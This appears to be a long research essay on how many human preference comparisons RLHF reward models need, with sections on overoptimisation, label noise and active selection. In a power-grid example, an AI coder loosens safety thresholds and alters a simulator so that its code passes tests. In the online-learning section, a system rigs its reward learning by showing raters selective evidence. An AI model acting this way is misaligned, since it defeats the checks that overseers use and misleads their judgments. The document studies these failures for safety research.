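The Nottingham experiment provides little evidence that people form sharper preferences when they think for longer. Participants could see all their answers about a lottery in one table and revise them, yet most still reported being unsure. When 14 of the lotteries came up a second time, the average zone of uncertainty widened for seven and narrowed for seven. But people can repeat a task without thinking hard about it, and there is little to discover about a lottery with two prizes. Raters of AI answers can look things up, and those who did so in the work of Liu, Zeng and colleagues produced far more useful labels.

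A more elaborate procedure can also take longer and do worse. In *JudgmentBench*, scoring outputs against an expert's list of criteria took a median of 4.73 minutes, while comparing outputs took a median of 1.92 minutes and was better at identifying the higher-quality one.

The formula at the start of this section can be used to calculate how much slower judging must reduce bias to justify the extra time. Suppose each judgment takes six times as long, about the increase in *PERSONAJUDGE* when raters explained their reasons aloud, and its random error stays the same. With b at 0.1 and s at 1, 600 quick judgments have a typical error of 0.108. In the same time, raters could make 100 slow judgments, which would match that error only if they cut the bias from 0.1 to 0.04. With ten times as much rater time, 1,000 slow judgments would be more accurate than 6,000 quick ones if they brought the bias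 below 0.096. A developer with few labels therefore needs strong evidence that deliberation helps, but a bias reduction of about 4% can be enough to justify it when there are many.

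## How much better does an AI system get with more comparisons?

More comparisons make a policy better, but each further improvement takes far more comparisons than the last. In this section, precision means the true quality of the policy's answers. The best current evidence, which comes from simulated raters, suggests that a developer with a thousand comparisons needs about four times as many to improve a policy's gain by 10%, and a developer with a million needs about 18 times as many.

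### True reward rises, then falls

Drawing a curve of true quality with human raters takes many judgments for each of many policies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a simulated rater instead, as Aouad and colleagues later did. The simulated rater in the 2022 paper was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised policies against them.

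They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy alone: it writes N answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Picking from more answers also moves the output further from what the policy would usually write, by a KL divergence of

log N − (N − 1)/N

where log is the natural logarithm, as it is throughout this section. The best of 1,000 answers is at a KL divergence of about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 at about 10.

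With both methods, the true reward rose at first and later fell, even though the small reward model's own scores kept going up. For best-of-N sampling, a simple formula described the curve:

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

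The constants α and β changed smoothly as the reward model got larger, but followed no clean pattern as the number of comparisons increased. More comparisons did give a higher true reward and a smaller decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times made no difference to the true reward, while four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially, so the benefit came from the new labels and not from longer training.

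Old comparisons still have some value when developers repeat the cycle of labelling and training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested reward models trained on every comparison collected so far against others trained on a sample of them or on only the newest batch. Using all the comparisons did the most to prevent the decline in true reward.

### Why the gain grows so slowly

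Aouad and colleagues propose the law for data size that was missing in 2022. They prove that no policy can beat

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

- The gain is the policy's average true reward minus the starting policy's.
- σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers.
- K is the KL budget.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

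Leaving out the constants, the gain is of order √min(log M, K).

The proof uses a simplified setting in which each answer in a large pool has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution. Each answer is eligible for a given prompt with probability p. Raters compare M pairs, which the developers choose without knowing the rewards or the prompt.

First, suppose every reward is known and only the KL budget limits the policy. Excellent answers are rare under the starting policy, so a policy that usually gives them must make them far more likely, which increases its KL divergence from the starting policy. Raising the average reward by two standard deviations takes a KL divergence of at least 2, three takes at least 4.5, and four takes at least 8. In general, a KL budget of K lets the average reward rise by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the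 starting policy.

Suppose the budget is unlimited, so that only the data limit the policy. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Since the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of any other answer is just the average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt. Even with their exact rewards, the policy could do no better than give the best one, and the best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, it is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 draws, 2.5 with 100, 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000.

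Neither step depends on how developers fit the reward model, so a better fitting method cannot raise the limit. Noisy labels cannot raise it either.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the upper limit. Developers pick about √(2M) answers and have raters compare each pair once. Error-free labels give a complete ranking. With noisy labels, ranking the answers by their share of wins works nearly as well once there are enough answers. The gain follows the same formula with roughly √M in place of M. That halves the logarithm, so for large M and K the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

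The KL budget should therefore grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of what the reward model learned from the raters unused, and a larger one lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors. For best-of-N sampling, K is about log N − 1, so a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can use the reward model to choose from roughly ten times as many answers. This rule does not give a starting value for the budget, because p is unknown.

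The theory's weak point is its assumption that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Developers train reward models to score answers no rater has seen. If the true reward were a weighted sum of 4,096 features, enough comparisons would determine the weights. The reward model could then pick the best of any number of new answers, and the data would no longer limit the gain. The theory partly accounts for this ability to generalise through p, but p is a fixed number. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether real reward models follow √log M.

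### Testing the curve

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that people had given to chatbots, about a third of them on coding, and had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 answers to each. They grouped the answers into 300 pairs per prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter simulated rater labelled each pair. At a minute per comparison, people would have needed 5,000 hours to label all 300,000 pairs.

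The researchers trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested the models on 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 answers. For each model, they tried best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true gain. They also tried reweighting the stored answers by e^(reward/τ), which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

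In some runs, the simulated rater made random errors according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true gain that each formula accounts for, for four of the ten settings.

| Reward model | Labels | Optimisation | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
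| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly does not grow in proportion to M or √M, but whether it grows as √log M or log M is much less certain. Statistical tests favoured √log M for both larger reward models when the labels were exact. They could not separate the two forms for the smallest model, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy.

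Each formula had the form a + b × f(M), where a and b were adjustable, so the fits test the shape of the curve, not the size of the gain. Each fit uses only ten reward models, which appear to be successive checkpoints of one training run, so their errors are probably related.

The fits also don't test the rule for the KL budget. The researchers found the best N by looking at the true reward, which a developer with human raters cannot do. The largest N corresponds to a KL budget of only 8. In the theory, the data would limit the gain all the way to 300,000 comparisons only if p were below about 0.5%. With a larger p, the budget would have become the tighter limit before that point.

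No human raters took part, and the developers never used earlier answers to choose pairs. No one trained a policy either, since both methods select from answers the original policy had already written. Training may achieve less, as *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that policies trained against a reward model improved considerably less on reasoning tasks than best-of-N sampling with the same reward model. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true reward than best-of-N sampling.

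The gain also depends on the starting policy. Using the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues measured an average gain on reasoning tasks of 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. The same labels may therefore improve a strong system less than a weak one.

### The price of another 10%

If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, a 10% larger gain requires log M to be 1.21 times as large. M then rises to M^1.21, which is M^0.21 times as many comparisons. If the gain is proportional to log M instead, a 10% larger gain requires M^0.1 times as many.

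| Comparisons so far | Multiplier if gain follows √log M | Multiplier if gain follows log M |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 18 | 4.0 |

At a minute per comparison, a developer with a thousand comparisons would go from 17 hours of rating to 71, and one with a million from about 17,000 hours to 303,000. The predictions of two curves that fit the experiment almost equally well therefore differ more than fourfold at a million comparisons.

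These figures leave out the constants, which could change them a lot. If p is 0.5%, a million comparisons contain about 10,000 answers that suit a given prompt, and the multiplier under √log M drops from 18 to about 7. The gain would also be smaller, because the policy would have fewer answers to choose from.

The curve describes comparisons collected in advance. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead chose pairs while the policy trained. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, they matched the results an ordinary method achieved with 200,000.

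### How this fits with the inverse-square rule

The inverse-square rule and the √log M relationship can both hold in the same project, because the first describes the error in a score and the second describes how good an answer the policy can find.

Suppose a developer uses about 300,000 comparisons to compare every pair among 774 answers to one prompt. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the typical error in an answer's score is about 0.08. The best answer is about 3.2 above the average.

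The developer then pays for four times as many comparisons. Using them all on the same 774 answers cuts the typical error to 0.04, in line with the inverse-square rule. But the old scores were already good enough to pick the best answer or one nearly as good, so the policy's answer improves by a few hundredths at most. The money is better spent on comparisons across a larger set of 1,549 answers, which raises the best answer to about 3.4 above the average, a gain of only 6%.

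Zhu and colleagues bound how far a policy falls short of the best one, and in their bounds the number of comparisons needed to reduce that shortfall to ε is proportional to 1/ε². Aouad and colleagues measure how much the policy has improved from its starting point. A policy can be very close to the best of the answers that raters have covered while much better answers remain out of reach.

### New questions or more answers to old ones?

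In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, the larger datasets also covered more prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered a thousand. Some of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

Hou and colleagues separated the effect of more questions from the effect of more solutions per question. They trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 maths questions, either using all the questions and varying the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40, or keeping 40 solutions per question and varying the share of questions from an eighth to all of them. Each reward model then picked the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. For the same total number of training solutions, the reward models trained on more questions consistently did better, and by a larger margin when choosing from 64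 solutions. The training used no human preferences, because maths solutions are right or wrong, so the result may not carry over fully to matters of taste.

New questions can help even if they all cover one subject. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes on public forums into preference pairs and trained a separate reward model on 800,000 pairs from each source. On RewardBench, a standard test of pair accuracy, the model trained on the question-and-answer site StackExchange scored 84.4%, the one trained on Reddit 77.0% and the one trained on Quora 69.0%. Another model, trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board, scored 83.3%. One subject with careful answers and informed voters produced a more accurate model than a broad mix of subjects from a less careful crowd.

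In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on growing samples of four public preference datasets and measured pair accuracy. More data helped on test pairs from the same dataset, though larger reward models gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF were more useful than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Liu, Zeng and colleagues likewise found that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets did no better than one trained on a mixture they had assembled and checked themselves.

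Pair accuracy is an imperfect predictor of the policy's quality, so these results don't establish that 10,000 well-chosen comparisons also train a better AI system. But they make it hard to accept any curve that predicts quality from the number of comparisons alone. A curve like Aouad and colleagues' describes the effect of collecting more data of the same kind.

More data may also help with only some kinds of judgment. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on 15 million pairs from StackExchange. As the data grew, the models' prediction error fell steadily on tests with deliberately planted mistakes. On questions with a correct answer, it fell mainly for the larger models. It showed no trend on tests of subjective preference, the kind of judgment raters are mainly hired for. The researchers suspect that their models learned to ignore style while the people or AI systems who labelled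 those tests rewarded it, which would mean the problem lies partly in the tests.

Developers can also train the policy on more prompts, which requires no new human labels, but this doesn't solve the problem. Hou and colleagues trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts, and its performance on most reasoning tasks rose quickly and then levelled off, although its reward model scores kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance got worse as the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%, perhaps because good prompts are scarce.

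### How much do wrong labels matter?

Wrong labels do surprisingly little harm when random and fairly rare. When Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs, four reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy across four datasets. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench with clean labels, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and 75.7% when half were.

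Random swaps weaken a preference without reversing it. If 75% of raters prefer A and a developer swaps 30% of the labels, 60% of the recorded choices still favour A. Detecting a 60/40 split takes about 190 judgments, compared with 29 for a 75/25 split, so the swaps have the same effect as discarding about 85% of the labels. If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, discarding 85% of 300,000 comparisons reduces it by only about 8%.

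The swaps distort the scores more than their order. In this example, the estimated reward gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.41. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect in their reward models, whose predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they swapped more labels.

The number of judgments needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half. Swapping 40% of the labels turns the 75/25 split into 55/45, which takes 780 judgments to detect, and swapping 45% turns it into 52.5/47.5, which takes about 3,100. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in the quality of trained policies, measured by how often their answers won. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped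 slightly at an error rate of 45% but was harmful at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

A developer whose raters are right 80% of the time may therefore gain little by paying for perfect labels, if the mistakes are spread evenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that mistakes are usually uneven, because raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that training a policy amplifies the errors a reward model has learned. With an average error rate of 20%, most raters can still choose the worse answer on some types of prompt, and collecting more comparisons does not correct a mistake that raters share.

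## How precise must the model be when a capable system optimises against it?

A reward model can be right about almost everything and still lead to disaster if a capable system finds a case it gets wrong. In this section, a reward model is precise enough if it remains safe under hard optimisation. One theorem implies that reaching that precision can take millions or even billions of comparisons. The theorem rests on strong assumptions, and under weaker ones the same formula can give only a few.

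### One wrong score

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

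Three of the four learned scores are exactly right, but a system that picks the highest score crashes the trains.

A system that optimises less strongly may do well with the same scores. Suppose it starts by choosing the crash 1% of the time and each of the other settings 33% of the time. Optimisation then reweights these probabilities by e^(k × learned score), where k is the optimising power and corresponds to 1/τ, as training with a KL penalty does.

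| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.001 |

Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of rise and fall in language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger.

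This reward model would look good if tested on the starting policy's choices, where its typical error is only 0.1 because the crash is so rare. In a larger railway with ten switches and 1,024 possible settings, a single wrong score could still lead the system to choose the worst setting, even with 99.9% of the scores correct and 99.8% of the pairs in the right order.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people value some states more than others and consider none perfect, any test that tolerates one wrong state can pass a reward whose maximisation leads to the worst state. Perfect states provide some protection, because the learned reward must then undervalue all of them and overvalue the worst state to cause this failure. If 100 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, the failure would take 101 wrong scores, or about 10% of the total. Cross and colleagues also find that when the states form a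 continuum, no tolerance for error is strict enough to prevent it.

These results assume that the errors fall in the worst possible places. If instead ten settings chosen at random get random scores between 0 and 1, and the best correct score is 0.9, there is a 65% chance that at least one wrong score exceeds 0.9. The system will probably still pick a wrongly scored setting, but that setting will be a random one, so how bad it is depends on how bad a typical setting is.

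### Accuracy on average

Fluri and colleagues showed that low training error does not guarantee a good policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much a small average error can cost. They measure the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and prove that for any method of choosing an answer there are cases where

loss ≥ ¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

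The loss is the shortfall in true reward compared with a better policy, and C is a coverage coefficient of at least 16. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, C is 1 divided by that answer's starting probability.

Suppose the better answer has a starting probability of 1%, so C is 100. A typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 0.1 then allows a loss of at least 0.25. To lower this bound to 0.05, the typical error must be at most 0.02, or at most 0.002 if the starting probability is 0.01%. An answer that is a hundred times rarer thus requires a typical error ten times smaller, which takes a hundred times as many comparisons under the inverse-square rule. A stronger optimiser can reach rarer answers, so it needs a more precise reward model for the same acceptable loss.

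A stricter standard is that the reward model should never prefer the worse of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that this standard is practically unattainable for sufficiently large sets of policies, because the only rewards that meet it are equivalent to the true reward or trivial, meaning they rate all policies as equally good. For a finite set of policies, some imperfect but useful rewards meet the standard. Failing to meet it may be harmless, since misordering two excellent policies is enough to fail.

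Actual reward models follow this pattern only loosely. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy had a weak positive correlation with the quality of the policy trained on it, and that reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of different quality.

### The information a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, asks how much people would have to tell a very capable system before it could safely maximise a fixed reward. In one example, an AI system writes code for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The system reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, then changes the simulator so its code still passes the tests. The developers could forbid this once they knew about it,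 but they can't list every such failure in advance.

The paper measures precision by mutual information, the number of bits that the learned reward carries about the true one. If everything the system learns about people's wishes comes from a message of n bits, the learned reward cannot contain more than n bits about them, so the precision required sets a minimum length for the designer's message. A variable-length message can be slightly shorter on average, but only by about 23 bits in 2.3 million. Each comparison provides at most one bit, even if developers choose each question in light of the earlier answers.

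The paper's main theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [s log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u))]

- s is the safety threshold, the lowest acceptable average true reward, on a scale where no outcome is worth more than 1.
- u is the uninformed level. It is the average true reward that a capable system would achieve by maximising an objective unrelated to people's wishes, plus half the standard deviation of that reward.
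- a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable system trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face.

The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence, which measures the information needed to raise the average from u to s. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, guaranteeing a safe one takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Getting a safe one half the time takes at least 2.3 bits.

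The factor 1/a is there because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. In the paper's simplest case, each outcome falls at random into one of 1/a groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The system will know which group that is when it acts, but the designer has to specify the reward beforehand. The reward therefore has to identify a safe outcome in nearly every group. With a million groups, that means nearly a million safe outcomes, although the system will use only one.

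The table shows what the formula gives for several hypothetical cases, with rater time at one minute per comparison and one bit per comparison.

| Safety threshold | Uninformed level | Attainability | Minimum bits | Rater time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million | 39,000 hours |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | One in a million | 5.5 million | 92,000 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | One in a million | 5.6 million | 94,000 hours |
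| 0.5 | 0.4 | One in a million | 29,000 | 490 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a billion | 2.3 billion | 39 million hours |

The first case needs about 19 times as many comparisons as the 121,428 judgments behind *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Real raters make mistakes, so each label provides only the 0.20 to 0.44 bit estimated earlier, and the first case would take 5 to 12 million labels. These figures are minimums, so even a dataset of that size could be inadequate.

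Requiring a safer system raises the number of bits needed by relatively little. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the bits by 2.4, while making the most attainable outcome a thousand times less attainable multiplies them by a thousand. The huge totals therefore come mainly from uncertainty about the world the system will act in.

### Does the argument hold for real preferences?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a learner told that one blackout is bad could infer nothing about any other blackout. Real preferences have far more structure. If the true reward were a weighted sum of 4,096 known features, storing each weight to 20 bits would take about 82,000 bits. Learning the weights would take more than 82,000 comparisons, but neither number would grow with the number of outcomes.

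Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy relax the assumption by dividing the outcomes into known groups, giving every outcome in a group the same reward, and keeping the groups independent of each other. The formula stays the same, except that a becomes the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same environments, so if one member of a group is unattainable, the others usually are too.

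That argument is the weakest step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes in which the lights stay on, and each is attainable in one environment in a million. If all are attainable in the same environment, a remains one in a million and the minimum remains 2.3 million bits. If their attainability is independent, a capable system can reach at least one of them in 63% of environments, and the minimum falls below 4 bits. A power grid is presumably somewhere in between. A capable operator could keep the lights on in most weather and with most patterns of demand, even though the exact record of events would differ every time.

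The paper's own estimate for the coding system is much higher than those in the table. An outcome for that system is a full record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and the contingency plan might contain millions or billions of such outcomes. But the formula counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not the bits needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, that takes about ten bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

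The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the system can attain. In a companion paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain why the state of the world usually carries information about human preferences. People have long been changing the world to suit themselves. Evolution has also fitted their preferences to their surroundings, which is why they want the oxygen that the air contains. A system could therefore learn something about preferences from the state of the world without asking a rater.

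Pretraining on human writing is another source of information about preferences. In plain text at eight bits per character, 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, or one book of roughly 50,000 words. Language models train on far more text than that, much of it about what people value, fear and forbid. The theorem's total includes information from every source, so comparisons need to supply only what the other sources don't.

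It is hard to say how much a model learns about human preferences from text. Most text has nothing to do with choosing among the outcomes a system will face, and some of it misrepresents what people want. The knowledge also has to affect the reward that the system maximises. A model can predict that people dislike blackouts while its training rewards it only for reducing the number of recorded outages. Still, if the model has the knowledge, a modest number of comparisons might be enough to make the reward depend on it. A requirement of 2.3 million bits means 2.3 million comparisons only if the learner starts with no knowledge of human preferences.

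The uninformed level is uncertain too. An early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* defined catastrophe by what a maximally competent system would achieve with a goal unrelated to human preferences. In the companion paper, Marklund and colleagues call that definition problematic because it depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. They now measure catastrophe against two values, the value people would get if nobody deployed the system and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a computer-game city replaced by random blocks. In a worked example on a grid, these values are 7.8 and 0, so a system that achieves 3.9 has lost half the value people would have had without it.

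The new definition better describes what counts as a catastrophe, but the formula still needs a numerical estimate of how a capable system with an unrelated goal would behave. If such a system mostly left people alone, the uninformed level might be 0.4 instead of 0.01, and the minimum would be 29,000 bits instead of 2.3 million.

Finally, the theorem applies to a system that maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. An instruction never to touch the simulator, whatever the results, is a different kind of objective. Today's models are also usually frozen after training, and the paper leaves open whether a frozen model behaves as if it were maximising anything. The theorem is a good argument against giving a fixed objective to an extremely capable optimiser, but it doesn't estimate how many labels the next language model needs.

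### Limiting the optimisation

The first remedy in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is to hold the system back, either by keeping its policy close to a starting policy or by stopping training early. The paper proves that, however few bits of preference information people supply, some learned reward containing no more than that many bits and some level of optimising power let the system do better than the best policy chosen without any such information. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the policies that look equally good beforehand actually differ in value.

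The proof adds a large amount of random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. The noise is unrelated to the true reward, so it cancels out on average, and optimising slightly for higher scores still increases the true reward.

Not every imprecise reward behaves like this. If all four settings in the railway example start equally likely, the average true value falls as soon as optimisation begins, from 0.500 to 0.486 at k = 1. The single error is so closely tied to the worst outcome that even weak optimisation does harm. Errors that raters share could have the same effect.

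If developers limit how far the system optimises against the model, they no longer need at least millions of comparisons, because almost any number allows some improvement. The number they need then depends on how much improvement they want, and each further gain still takes many more comparisons than the last. Raters also have to help find the point at which to stop optimising, because the learned reward keeps rising after the true value starts to fall. Comparing five levels of optimisation, each with the next, would take about 3,100 judgments if the true split in each comparison were 55/45, or 52 hours at a minute per judgment.

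Rare disasters are harder to check for. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster that occurs once in 100,000 outcomes, raters would have to inspect about 300,000 outcomes, which would take 5,000 hours.

The choice of limit also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty works well if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the starting policy. For example, raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% requires a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the change adds 10 points to the average score and almost nothing to the true reward. Kwa and colleagues found that the existing reward models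 they tested were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future ones may differ.

Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top share of the options instead of always taking the best. In the railway example with 1,024 settings and one fatal error, choosing from the top 10% would cause a crash about once in a hundred times. Always taking the top option would cause one every time, so this is a large improvement, but the risk is still too high for any railway to accept.

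Huang and colleagues built a method that discounts high scores for answers the starting policy would rarely give. When they used an imperfect reward model to select answers to school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew under best-of-N sampling, but did not fall with their method. Neither a quantilizer nor this method requires extra comparisons, but both give up some of the improvement a perfect reward model would allow.

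### Learning preferences during use

The other remedy is to keep updating the reward while the system works. People can correct the system as they watch it act, the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn about preferences directly from its surroundings.

Letting the system ask after it finds out which group is attainable could greatly reduce the effort, because nobody has to write the whole contingency plan in advance. In the simple case with a million groups, the designer needs 2.3 million bits only because the attainable group is unknown. Once it is known, a single entry in the plan is enough, and ensuring a safe outcome takes about seven error-free comparisons.

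The effort then grows with the number of new situations. A system that met a thousand unrelated situations a day would need 7,000 comparisons daily, or 117 hours of rating. After 11 months, raters would have made as many comparisons as the fixed reward required at the outset. The number should be much smaller if the situations resemble one another. For example, the interface designed by Wang, Liu and Jin queries raters only when the reward functions that fit their earlier answers disagree.

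Raters also have to understand what the system proposes and answer before it does anything irreversible. For the power grid, an engineer might have to read a change to a simulator and work out why it matters, which takes well over a minute.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a formal guarantee that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy, so the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

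A system that learns its reward while maximising it may also have a reason to interfere with the learning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show that such a system can steer the process towards a reward that is easier to maximise, or refuse to learn at all. For instance, it might show raters only evidence that favours its preferred plan, and further comparisons based on that evidence would not correct the reward. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the system cannot steer it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* leaves open the conditions under which continual learning would prevent a catastrophe, so nobody yet knows how many comparisons would be enough.

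## How much is saved by choosing which comparisons to ask?

Developers can save labels through active selection, which means choosing the comparisons they expect to learn the most from. In one experiment with a simulated rater, active selection and continual training together needed less than a tenth as many labels as ordinary RLHF. Earlier methods had reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five. Some methods do worse than choosing comparisons at random.

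In the mathematical results below, precision means a small error in a score, or a correct ordering or classification of items. In most of the experiments, it means the quality of the trained policy.

### If raters never made mistakes

Suppose developers want to score a new answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and they have reference answers at every score on that scale. A rater who makes no errors can tell them whether the new answer is better or worse than any reference. They start with the reference at 0.5. If the new answer is better, they try 0.75, and they keep halving the remaining range. After ten comparisons the range is 1/1,024 wide, so they know the score to about one part in a thousand. This procedure, called binary search, takes few comparisons even for high precision, because ten more make the error about another thousand times smaller.

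If reference answers are picked at random, the range of possible scores left after n comparisons is about 2/n wide on average, so narrowing it to one part in a thousand takes about 2,000 comparisons. Most of those comparisons add no information. For example, once developers know that the score is between 0.4 and 0.5, they can predict the result of a comparison with a reference answer that scores 0.9.

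*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) extends this idea to ranking. Sorting 1,000 items ordinarily takes about 10,000 comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak assume that the items have known positions in a space of d dimensions, and that a person prefers whichever item is closer to an unknown ideal point. They compare this to an eye test. A doctor can find a good lens among millions of possible prescriptions with a handful of "better or worse?" questions, presumably because the doctor knows how the prescriptions relate to one another.

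Each comparison of two items shows which side of the boundary halfway between them the ideal point is on. As answers accumulate, the region that could contain the ideal point shrinks. The algorithm adds items to the ranking one at a time, in random order, and requests a comparison only if its boundary crosses the remaining region. Otherwise, earlier answers already determine the result.

When the kth item arrives, the chance that earlier answers haven't already settled any particular comparison with an earlier item is on the order of 1/k². There are k − 1 earlier items, so the new item needs only about 1/k comparisons on average. Adding up 1/k for all n items gives roughly log n, and the full result is on the order of d log n comparisons per ranking on average. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements still need at least n − 1 comparisons.

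For 1,000 items in two dimensions, more than 100 billion rankings are possible, so any method needs at least 37 yes-or-no answers to identify one. Developers who picked pairs at random would need to compare at least 71% of the 499,500 pairs, about 353,000, for an even chance of determining the ranking. The difference is so large because the whole ranking has to be right, including the order of the two closest items. A developer who could accept 1% of pairs in the wrong order would need far fewer random comparisons.

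### What noise does to binary search

Binary search soon leaves only comparisons between answers that are close together, where raters make the most mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, establishing which of two answers is better takes about 34 judgments if the gap between them is 1, about 3,200 if it is 0.1, and about 320,000 if it is 0.01. The inverse-square rule therefore still applies, and each halving of the range takes four times as many judgments as the one before.

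Measuring a score with an error of ε takes at least 4/ε² judgments, however well the comparisons are chosen. This Fisher information bound already covers the best case, in which every comparison is a near tie, the most informative kind under the Bradley–Terry model.

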